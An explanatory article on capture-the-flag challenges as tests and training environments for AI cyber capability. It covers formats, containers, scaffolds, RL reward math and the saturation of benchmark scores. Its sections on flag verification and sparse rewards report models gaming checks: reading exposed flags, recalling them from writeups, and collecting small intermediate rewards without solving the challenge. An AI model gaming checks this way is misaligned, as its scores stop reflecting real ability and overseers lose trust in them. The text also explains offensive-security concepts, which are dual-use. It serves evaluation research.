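# Capture-the-flag benchmarks for AI cyber capability: how they work as tests and training environments, and what their scores show

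## What a capture-the-flag challenge is and how a model attempts one

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer security exercise. Its author builds a program, website or file with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the flag, where only someone who exploits that weakness should be able to read it. Submitting the correct string proves that the challenge was solved. Hackers have played these games at conferences since 1996, and universities use them for teaching. AI developers and researchers now give the same challenges to language models to measure how well they can find and exploit weaknesses and, increasingly, to train them. A developer's claim that a model "solved 90% of the challenges" normally means that it submitted the correct flag for 90% of them.

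### The flag

A flag is usually a few dozen characters long and has no value except as proof that the player broke in. Players often know where the flag is, and the hard part is getting access to it. *News Letter 3*, a newcomers' guide in the documentation of a 2016 contest between machines, gives an example in which the player knows from the start that the flag is in a file named "flag" in some user's home directory, but must get past the file's permissions to open it.

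Most competitions publish a standard format for flags, typically the name of the event followed by some text in curly brackets, so that players can recognise a flag and a program can check it without a judge. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two kinds of text inside the brackets. Some challenge writers use a random string, which nobody can guess. Others prefer a short phrase, often a joke about the solution, which a player who has recovered half of it can sometimes complete. A few competitions ask a question instead, such as which address attacked a server, but this tends to cause arguments about what counts as the answer.

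### Jeopardy and attack-defence

Competitions come in two main formats. In one, called jeopardy after the American quiz show, the organisers post a set of unconnected challenges. Each consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. Teams can attempt the challenges in roughly any order and cannot interfere with one another. The organisers may fix the points for each challenge in advance, or lower them as more teams solve it, using the number of solves as a proxy for difficulty.

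In an attack-defence contest, every team receives an identical server running several flawed programs, called services. Each team looks for the flaws, patches them on its own server and exploits them to steal flags from the other teams. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) explains the mechanics with a toy social network. The organisers' scoring program creates an account on a team's copy of the network and sets the account's status message to the flag. It can then log in with the account's password to confirm that the service still works. Only the organisers have that password, so a rival team that reads the status must have found a flaw. The scoring program replaces the flag from time to time, so attackers must break in again to keep scoring. A team could block every attack by switching its service off, so the organisers also penalise teams whose services stop responding.

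Vigna and colleagues held that only attack-defence contests deserved the name "capture the flag", and compared jeopardy challenges to a take-home test. But Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that more than 87% of 879 public events between 2015 and 2020 were jeopardy contests. Attack-defence made up nearly a quarter of in-person events but only about 5% of online ones, probably because it costs more to set up and is hard to scale. Jeopardy challenges also suit model testing because the result does not depend on who else is playing, so a researcher can run a single challenge years after the competition.

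### From DEF CON to the Cyber Grand Challenge

The first capture-the-flag game took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its organisers made it more formal in 1999, according to *News Letter 3*, or in 2000, according to *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018), a talk by one of the people who ran the contest from 2013 to 2017. The contest soon had more applicants than places. In *defcon prequal* (2005), the player kees recalled that the two previous contests had also needed a qualifying round. *The Order of the Overflow*, a bid by Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe to run the contest from 2018, credits DEF CON with introducing both the qualifier and the jeopardy board, though the bidders had reason to praise the contest. University contests also grew, and the iCTF, which Vigna's group runs from Santa Barbara, went from 7 teams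 in 2003 to 123 in 2013.

On 4 August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-defence contest with no human players. DARPA (2016) reported that seven teams from companies and universities reached the final, each with an automated system that had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, use them to attack its rivals and patch its own copy. The log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* covers 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. According to Genovese, a system submitted a small attack program, and the scoring computers ran it in isolation to see whether it seized control of the target or leaked the target's memory. Human players submit strings of text instead.

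A system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Tom Geller reported in Communications of the ACM that the top score was less than 11% above the bottom one, and that availability mattered a great deal because it was a multiplier in the scoring. DEF CON then invited Mayhem into its human contest, where it finished last of 15. Mike Walker, who managed the programme at DARPA, had said that any other result would be shocking.

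Mayhem and its rivals were tools built specifically to analyse compiled programs, and they could play only in a simplified computing environment that DARPA had designed for them. The DEF CON organisers moved the human players to that environment too so that Mayhem could compete, which Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say many of the players resented. A language model doesn't need a special environment, because it reads the same description as a human player and types commands into the same tools.

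### What the challenges ask for

Organisers sort jeopardy challenges into categories. Janse van Rensburg and Baker counted 26 categories across 22 prominent events, but most challenges fall into one of six.

- Cryptography challenges supply an encrypted message, or a service that uses a cipher badly. They call on mathematics and on an eye for the place where an implementation departs from a sound design.
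- Web challenges present a website, often with a database behind it, that will give up the flag to the wrong kind of input. The player needs to know how sites handle logins, requests and stored data.
- Reverse engineering challenges supply a compiled program, usually without its source code and with no server to attack. The skill is working out from machine instructions what the program does.
- Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", puts a flawed program on a server. The player has to craft input that makes the program misbehave in a useful way, which takes a detailed grasp of how software uses memory.
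- Forensics challenges supply a disk image, a damaged file or a recording of network traffic. The player identifies the format and recovers what is in it.
- Miscellaneous challenges are the remainder, and may call for little more than ordinary programming and some ingenuity. Solving a computer-generated maze is a typical one.

Some challenge categories resemble real attacks more than others. Difficult events tend to focus on binary exploitation, web and reverse engineering because these mimic real exploits, while beginners' events include more puzzles. Two models with the same overall percentage may therefore have solved quite different kinds of challenges.

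After an event, players publish writeups that explain how they solved each challenge. These have always been a large part of how people learn the game, and some organisers withhold prizes until the winners supply them. Writeups often reveal the answer as well as the method. An early example, 1@stPlace's *CTF 2006 Prequalifications* (2006), lists the DEF CON qualifying challenges by category, with the key the team recovered for each, so that later readers could check their work.

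### Preparing a challenge for a model

A challenge needs some repackaging before a model can attempt it. In *Cybench*, a test built from 40 competition challenges, Zhang, Perry and colleagues give an example with all the usual parts. The target is a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The model receives a written description of the task and a copy of the site's files, which it can search through a command line. It also receives the network address of the target service, a running copy of the site that contains the flag. To get the flag, the model has to notice that someone left a username and password in the files, and that the site mishandles one type of input when checking the one-time code. A flag checker then compares the model's answer with the correct string.

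The command line and the target service normally run inside containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and isolates it from the rest of the computer. This isolation protects other machines from the model's attacks. It also lets the tester start every attempt from the same state, whatever the last attempt damaged. Containers serve the same purpose in human contests. In the DEF CON qualifiers, Genovese's team gave each incoming connection its own container.

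Containers also keep old challenges usable. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that challenges sometimes stopped working after a competition, often because the web service players were meant to attack had gone offline. A container file lets anyone start the service again. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2020 QUALS* points visitors to one for each of that year's services.

A flag can be fixed or generated. A fixed flag is a string the challenge's author wrote for the competition, and it is the same in every copy and every attempt. Fixed flags are simple to handle, but they also appear in writeups. Zhang and colleagues, for example, print the website challenge's flag in their explanation of it. A generated flag is a new random string that the testing software writes into the target just before each attempt and gives to the checker at the same time. Attack-defence organisers have long used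 generated flags, changing them every few minutes. Jeopardy organisers also have a reason to try them, because players pass flags to one another. The team behind picoCTF, a contest for school pupils, has researched automatic challenge generation partly to prevent flag sharing.

Generating a new flag for each run is easy when the flag sits in a file on a server. It takes more work when the author has compiled the flag into a program or encrypted it in a message, because the software then has to rebuild the whole challenge each time. A new flag prevents a model from succeeding by submitting the old one from memory, but a model that has read the writeup may still know every step needed to find the new flag.

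### The attempt

A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to act on a server. The scaffold first sends the model the challenge description, a list of available tools, and instructions for calling them. The model replies with a command, such as one to list the files. The scaffold runs the command in the container and adds the output, including any error messages, to the record of the session. The model reads the updated record and writes its next command.

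The loop can repeat a few times or many hundreds of times. The model often works much as a person would, opening a file, guessing at the weakness, writing a short program to test the guess, reading the error and fixing the program. The attempt ends when the model submits the correct flag or reaches the tester's limit on steps, time, text or money. Some scaffolds report a wrong flag and let the model continue. A model may also give up, or refuse because the request looks like a crime. To make refusals less likely, Zhang and colleagues told each model that it was a cybersecurity expert assessing a system. They saw only five refusals across eight models, all from Claude 3 Opus.

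### A worked example

Suppose a teacher sets a first exercise in cryptography. The description tells the solver that a single-byte key scrambled the message and that the flag has the form `flag{...}`. There is one file, no server, and the file holds nine numbers:

76 70 75 77 81 69 93 70 87

A computer stores each of these characters as one byte, a number from 0 to 255 written as eight binary digits. The teacher chose one secret byte as the key and combined it with every character using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 where the digits of two bytes differ and 0 where they match. The letter f is 102, or 01100110, and the key was 42, or 00101010. Combining them gives 01001100, which is 76, the first number in the file. Applying the same key again restores the letter, so anyone who finds the key can read the message. A key of eight binary digits has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, few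 enough to try them all.

The model's first command displays the file. Its second runs a short program that applies each key from 0 to 255 to the nine numbers and prints the results as text. If the program has a mistake, the scaffold returns the error and the model corrects it. Nearly all the results are unreadable. Key 0, which changes nothing, gives `LFKMQE]FW`, and key 41 gives `eobdxlto~`. Key 42 gives `flag{owl}`, which is readable and has the expected format. The model submits it, the checker finds that it matches the stored string, and the attempt ends as a solve.

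The model can find the key faster by using the description, which gives f as the first letter of the message. It combines 76 with 102, the code for f, and gets the key, 42, without trying the other 255. Working out the key this way shows more skill than remembering `flag{owl}` from last year's writeup, but the checker receives the same nine characters from all three routes.

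## Why a flag suits both testing and training

A program can check a flag in far less than a second by comparing two short strings, while finding the flag may take an expert a day. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and that anyone who can check solutions automatically can also build a training environment. The same check can score a test. Developers therefore use flags both to measure models and to improve them, and most qualities that make a challenge good for one purpose also make it good for the other.

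### Checking, guessing and resetting

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Flags have the first three. They meet the fourth only partly, because a wrong flag nearly always means a failed attempt, but a right one may come from a shortcut. They lack the fifth, because a flag is either right or wrong, though Wei notes that most benchmarks share this limitation and that averaging many results gives a graded score.

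Occasionally the stored flag is wrong. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) packaged 658 old competition challenges for training. Some came with a small program that checks a submission against a hash, a fingerprint computed from the correct flag, so the files don't need to contain the flag. People had recorded these flags by hand, and Zhuo and colleagues found four errors. Such an error causes every correct solution to be scored as a failure.

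A model has almost no chance of guessing a random flag. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) has 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. A program that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and a model that spent every step of a long attempt guessing might try a few hundred. Some flags are ordinary phrases, but lucky guesses still seem to be rare. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that six models had recovered and attributed only one to a guess.

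Training takes many attempts, so the target has to be reusable. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a practice environment must be "resettable", "efficient" (it allows many attempts) and "rewardable" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Containers make a challenge resettable and efficient, and the flag makes it rewardable. Zhuo and colleagues reset the container for every attempt and, where the challenge allowed it, generated a new flag. They also changed port numbers and file paths and added harmless code, so that a model would not learn to rely on details unrelated to the weakness. A tester comparing two models would instead want everything except the flag to stay the same.

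Challenges also vary widely in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues drew Cybench's challenges from four competitions, and the first human team to solve each one took from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Some researchers write programs that generate challenges instead of collecting existing ones. For *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) generated 5,000 training challenges of 50 kinds and gave each challenge its own random settings and flag. The easy ones use ciphers that a person could break by hand in minutes, and the hard ones include flawed custom cryptosystems.

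Finally, checking only the flag allows a model to use any method to get it. Yan explains that most cyber benchmarks grade the outcome because there are so many ways to exploit a system. A benchmark author who graded the steps instead would have to foresee all of these ways, and might penalise a good attack for being unexpected. In training, a model graded on the outcome can discover a method that nobody has shown it.

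### Multiple choice, model graders and crashes

Multiple-choice questions are even simpler to run than flag challenges because they need no container or server, but they are easy to guess. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and eight guesses have a 90% chance of including at least one right answer. Training would reward that lucky guess as if it reflected knowledge.

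Lucky guesses are rarer when a question has more possible answers. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to label security information, and one task was to choose the right type of weakness from a catalogue of 944. A program can still check the answer. But naming a weakness is different from exploiting it. Milner and colleagues cite CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 tasks ranging from knowledge tests to simulated attacks, which found that knowledge of security did not translate into the ability to attack or defend.

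A second model can grade work that has no single right answer, such as an explanation or a partly successful attempt, but its verdicts can be inconsistent and running it costs money. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) used one to award partial credit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on training its models, requires the check for cybersecurity tasks to be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Xiaomi rejected model graders for those tasks because they gave different verdicts on the same submission from one run to the next, though it used them elsewhere, including for programming and design. Grading accounted for about $330,000, or 12.7%, of the cost of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning run. Comparing flags costs almost nothing, though running the containers still costs money.

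The closest alternative to checking for a flag is checking for a crash. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in open-source software, gives the model a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and the model must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The checker runs the input on the flawed version of the program and on a repaired version, and accepts it if only the flawed version crashes.

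Complex programs have many flaws, however. If the repaired version also fixes a second flaw, an input that triggers the second one will pass. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited a complete run by the model GLM-5.3 and concluded that 89 of its 1,286 passes had triggered the wrong flaw. Another 10 left too little evidence to tell. Without those 99, the pass rate falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu used a language model to judge the less obvious cases and say that the verdicts need independent validation, so the figures may change. The checker can also reject a correct input, because the input may crash both versions if the repair was incomplete.

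Xiaomi addressed this by accepting a crash only if its type and location match those in the original crash report. A simple text comparison can check this, so the same crash always gets the same verdict. This is an improvement, but matching will still misjudge some inputs. Ding and Wu point out that one flaw can cause several kinds of crash, and that two different flaws can crash the same function.

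A crash also shows only that a flaw is real, while capturing a well-hidden flag shows that the attacker gained access to something. ExploitGym, another benchmark that Yan describes, gives the model a crashing input for each of 898 real flaws and hides a flag that the model can reach only by running unauthorised code. Other benchmarks check for the effect of the attack directly. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a program that inspects the state of the operating system's core after each attempt and does not accept a crash or the model's claim of success as proof.

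Developers still train on crashes because there are so many of them. According to Xiaomi's report, the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, contain tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, whereas Zhuo and colleagues assembled 658 challenges. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effort to turn public vulnerability records into training tasks, in which the model must either reproduce a flaw or exploit it.

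### Learning from right and wrong flags

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt. The simplest scoring rule for a capture-the-flag challenge gives 1 for a correct flag and 0 for anything else, so an attempt that fails at the last step scores the same as a refusal.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the tokens in successful attempts become slightly more likely and those in failed attempts slightly less likely. This doesn't require anyone to write out a correct solution. The adjusted model then makes the next batch of attempts.

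Each adjustment is small, but the batches can be large. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks per batch with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, each typically 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks, and Xiaomi scored those by crashes rather than flags.

A success on a hard challenge deserves more weight than one on a challenge that the model nearly always solves. Older methods train a second model, known as a critic, to predict the score that an attempt should get. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *APR* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, calls the mainstream method, has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same challenge, and the software compares each with the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

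advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, within limits that stop any one update from changing the model too much.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and one finds the flag. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success therefore gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33, or about −0.38. If four attempts succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If seven succeed, each success gets only about +0.38, and the failure gets about −2.65. Some developers change the formula. The version in Xiaomi's report subtracts the mean but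 does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.875 and −0.125 in the first case.

In the basic method, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces any false leads the model followed before it found the flag, and discourages the correct steps in an attempt that failed only at the last command. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but they make learning slow when an attack takes many steps.

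A developer can also use the flag to filter training data. Zhuo and colleagues kept attempts that ended in a correct flag and trained other models to imitate them.

### The value of middling difficulty

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the formula divides zero by zero. To avoid this, the software either adds a tiny number to the divisor or sets the advantage to zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts, even though they used computing time.

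The chance of a wasted group depends on how hard the challenge is for the model. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and let G be the number of attempts in the group. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so the group is wasted with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Wasted groups, 8 attempts | Wasted groups, 16 attempts |
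|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

With groups of eight and a 1% chance of success, a developer would need about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. At 50%, the model can learn from almost every group. Developers commonly discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, then sample more until the batch is full. Xiaomi did this, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a mathematics and search model, describes the same practice. This keeps the discarded groups out of the update, but the developer has already spent compute on the attempts.

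Very hard challenges lead to what researchers call the sparse reward problem, in which a model that never finds a flag gets no information about which of its failed attempts came close. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well. Muzsai and colleagues gave rewards of 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to use a tool and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On hard challenges, however, models found the flag so rarely that they learned to collect the small rewards without pursuing a solution, so the team trained only on easy challenges. Rewards for steps closer to the goal may work better, and *Mastermind* (2026) describes a system that uses graded milestones on CyberGym tasks.

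A challenge is useful for training only for a while. A model may solve it 1% of the time at first, 50% after some training and 99% later on. A developer therefore needs challenges with a wide range of difficulty, or challenges that can be made harder as the model improves. *RLVE* (2025) describes training environments with an adjustable difficulty level. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and a higher level means a longer list.

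Testers face a similar problem. A challenge can't separate models if all of them solve it or none do. If every model in a comparison solves 20 of 40 challenges and none can solve another 10, only the remaining 10 can separate the models, and every score must fall between 50% and 75%. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, none solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, so the harder challenges didn't help to rank the models. CyberGym's creators recommend a subset of ten tasks for smaller studies. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), it balances flaws that leading models usually trigger with ones that they rarely do.

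The parallel is inexact because training depends on one model's chance of success at a particular moment, while a comparison depends on the differences between models. An unsolved challenge also has some value in a test, whereas a group of eight failures in training has no comparable value. If no model can solve any of the hardest challenges, that result helps people judge how dangerous the models are, and the challenges can still be used to test later models.

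### What a correct flag leaves out

The check verifies only the string, so a model that read the flag in an exposed file or remembered it from a writeup gets the same score of 1 as a model that obtained it through a genuine exploit. Milner and colleagues could confirm an exploit for only 62–87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark.

Shortcuts do more damage in training than in testing. A shortcut in a test inflates the score, but anyone with a record of the attempt can find the shortcut later and correct the score. In training, the shortcut changes the model. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, and does so by reading an exposed flag. That attempt gets +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that came close to the real exploit. The model becomes more likely to look for exposed flags, which produces more such successes for the next update to reinforce.

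Filtering has the same weakness. Milner and colleagues object that the attempts used to train models on CTF-Dojo were selected for producing the flag, and that nobody first examined how the model found it. This is slightly overstated, since Zhuo and colleagues read a fifth of the attempts, but they were checking that the model had not repeated hints from writeups, not that it had carried out the intended exploit.

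Xiaomi's handling of its programming tasks suggests a possible remedy, but it has drawbacks. A grading model reviews the attempts, and if it confirms that one relied on a leaked answer, the software changes that attempt's reward to 0 and recalculates the advantages. In the group of eight, this would make every reward 0 and leave the model nothing to learn from. It would also bring back the expense and inconsistency of a model grader, which are what make flags attractive.

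## Choosing the challenges: the main benchmarks and how their scores reached the ceiling

A benchmark fixes a set of challenges so that testers can compare models on the same ones. The choice of challenges determines much of the result, so a score of 90% means little unless the reader knows which challenges the model faced.

### Four sets, from school exercises to expert work

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the main sets. *InterCode* (2023) introduced it as part of a wider project on testing models that write code and react to its output. It contains 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for school pupils. Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators solved them in an average of three and a half minutes each.

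Some of the 100 challenges don't work. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten as erroneous. The prompt for one cryptography challenge, for example, mentions a file that is missing from the list of files supplied. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also leaves out some unsolvable challenges, and notes that Google DeepMind had excluded some too. Excluding ten unsolvable challenges raises the score of a model that solves 81 from 81% to 90%.

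*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) moved up to university level. The team started with 568 challenges from CSAW, an annual competition that New York University students organise. They checked challenges by hand, partly because the older ones depend on outdated software, and published the 200 they had validated, which date from 2017 to 2023. Each challenge's writer assigned it between 1 and 500 points based on how hard it looked.

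Zhang and colleagues wanted harder and more recent challenges for Cybench. They compared competitions by how many challenges still worked, how easy they were to run and how good the writeups were. They then chose 40 challenges from 2022 to 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. For each challenge, they wrote a script that carries out the solution, to prove that it is solvable.

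Cybench measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve a challenge. This is more objective than a challenge writer's guess, but it depends on who entered. HackTheBox attracted almost 4,500 teams and Glacier about 830, so the same solving time may not indicate the same difficulty in both. Although the competitions are labeled "professional", not every challenge in them is hard, and the first team solved the easiest in two minutes. Cybench's hardest challenges are much harder than any in the student sets. Zhang and colleagues judged one of the top-rated challenges in NYU CTF Bench to be comparable to a Cybench challenge that took 45 minutes.

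The fourth set is private and belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes four levels of difficulty, based on the skill and experience a person would need. The second level, apprentice, corresponds to less than a year of experience, and the top level, expert, typically to more than ten years. AISI calls the set "narrow" because each task tests a few skills on a self-contained target. It also gives each task a length, which is the time an expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours.

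### How the mix of categories changes the ranking

Cybench and NYU CTF Bench cover the same six categories in different proportions. Cryptography makes up 40% of Cybench and 26% of NYU CTF Bench, while binary exploitation makes up 5% of Cybench and about 20% of NYU CTF Bench.

| Category | Cybench | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 52 |
| Web | 8 | 19 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 51 |
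| Forensics | 4 | 15 |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 24 |
| Binary exploitation | 2 | 39 |
| Total | 40 | 200 |

A model that cannot solve any binary exploitation challenges could score up to 95% on Cybench but only up to 80.5% on NYU CTF Bench. The difference matters because binary exploitation is one of the categories closest to real attacks.

The mix can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented models. Model A solves 80% of cryptography challenges and 20% of binary exploitation challenges, Model B solves 60% and 80%, and both solve half of everything else. On Cybench, their expected numbers of solves are:

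Model A: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 22 = 24.2, or 60.5%

Model B: 0.6 × 16 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 22 = 22.2, or 55.5%

On NYU CTF Bench, the same abilities give:

Model A: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 39 + 0.5 × 109 = 103.9, or about 52%

Model B: 0.6 × 52 + 0.8 × 39 + 0.5 × 109 = 116.9, or about 58%

Model A leads Model B by five points on Cybench but trails it by more than six on the other benchmark. Someone worried about attacks on compiled software would miss Model B's strength by looking only at Cybench.

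Real results show a similar effect. The success rates by category that Shao and colleagues published imply that GPT-4 solved 10 of their 200 challenges and Claude 3 solved 8. Claude 3 solved three cryptography challenges and GPT-4 solved none. If each model had kept the same success rate in each category on Cybench's mix, Claude 3 would have scored 3.9% and GPT-4 3.6%. One more solve by either model could change the order again, so these figures can't establish which was better at hacking. But they show that the order depended on how many cryptography challenges the competition's organisers happened to write.

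### Public or private, old or new, easy or hard

Anyone can run a public set of challenges, so outsiders can check a developer's score, compare models from different companies and find mistakes such as the faulty challenges in InterCode-CTF. Zhang and colleagues released Cybench's code and data partly for this reason. OpenAI and AISI had already tested models on competition challenges, but outsiders could not easily repeat those tests.

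When challenges are published, often with their solutions, developers may also collect them as training data. A private set is less exposed to this risk. It also keeps dangerous material away from attackers, which is AISI's stated reason for withholding the details of its high-risk tasks. But readers then have to trust the tester. When AISI reports a success rate on expert-level tasks, outsiders cannot examine the tasks to judge whether they are expert-level.

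Some testers use both kinds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. It ran Cybench to allow comparison with other companies' models. It also worked with outside experts on challenges meant to be much harder than the public ones and more like real attacks.

Using old challenges involves a similar trade-off. They come with writeups, which help a tester confirm that they work, and with records of how human teams did, but a model is more likely to have seen them in training. Shao and colleagues found that Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the challenges from the 2022 CSAW final, more than the median human team's 1,321, but nothing on the 2023 challenges. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 events took place after the model's training data ended, so it may have done better on the older challenges because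 it had seen them. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4 did better on the newer challenges, scoring 300 points in the 2023 qualifier and none in either 2022 event.

Nearly half of the challenges in Cybench came out after December 2023, too late for the training data of almost every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Models from 2026 were trained on later data, which may include these challenges. The selection method makes this more likely, because the team favoured competitions with detailed writeups. Those writeups made it easier to check that the challenges were solvable, but they are also likely to be in later models' training data.

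The last choice is between many easy challenges and a few hard ones. Each challenge is worth half a percentage point in a set of 200 but 2.5 points in a set of 40, where a single lucky solve can decide which of two similar models ranks first. Easy challenges also take little effort to collect, while hard ones take experts a long time to build and even longer to solve, so testers have few of them. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them.

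Hard challenges leave room to measure better models, but they show little about the models that fail them. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each challenge into subtasks, such as naming the file that contains the flaw. Without this guidance, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus each solved 4 of the 40 challenges. On the subtasks, o1-preview scored 47% and Claude 3 Opus scored 37%. However, each subtask question also gives the model a hint about where to look.

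### From 40% to 100%

The table gives the best result in each of five publications. For NYU CTF Bench, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded in any of five attempts.

| Published | Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | InterCode-CTF | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 2024 | NYU CTF Bench | GPT-4 | 5% |
| 2024 | Cybench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| February 2026 | Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% |
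| April 2026 | Cybench | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

The scores in the first three rows come from different challenges and scaffolds, so they do not show models getting worse and then recovering. Llama 3 70B, a freely available model from Meta, solved 2 of Cybench's 40 professional-level challenges in a single attempt at each. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 solved none of 200 university-level CSAW challenges in five attempts. Cybench's easiest challenges may be easier than most of CSAW's, but the Llama model also lacked built-in support for calling the tools in Shao and colleagues' scaffold, which had to translate for it. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

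The rise on Cybench is easier to interpret because the challenges stayed nearly the same. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 challenges. It solved 8 when given three attempts at each and either web search or a more flexible command line. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 79% and Opus 4.6 in 93%. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges, and Opus 4.6 solved all 37 when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was saturated about eighteen months after its release, though Zhang and colleagues had hoped it would stay relevant for years.

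Some of the increase came from better test setups. The 2024 models could take only 15 steps, and their scaffold showed them only the three most recent. Opus 4.6 had a code editor and could run several command lines at once. Some of the later solves may also have used shortcuts.

It is hard to attribute all of the improvement on AISI's tasks to leaked solutions or larger token budgets, because the tasks were private and AISI allowed every model the same 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels. The best models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and in about 50% by 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete a task at the hardest level, expert, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level, with a limit of 50 million tokens.

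The last few points on Cybench are less reliable than the overall rise. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported a score of 100% for that model, averaged over ten attempts at each of 35 challenges. It also reported new scores for older models. Opus 4.5 went from 79% to 89% and Opus 4.6 from 93% to 100%, although neither model had changed. Dropping two more challenges cannot fully explain this. If Opus 4.5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at 37 challenges, removing two it had never solved would raise its score only to about 84%, so something else in the testing must have changed too. Opus 4.5's ten-point increase is almost as large as the 14-point gap between it and Opus 4.6 in the earlier card.

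Anthropic has dropped Cybench since reporting the Mythos Preview score. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists four cyber tests, including CyberGym, in which a model must trigger real flaws, but not Cybench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists five tests, again without Cybench. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had also retired CyberGym because of saturation.

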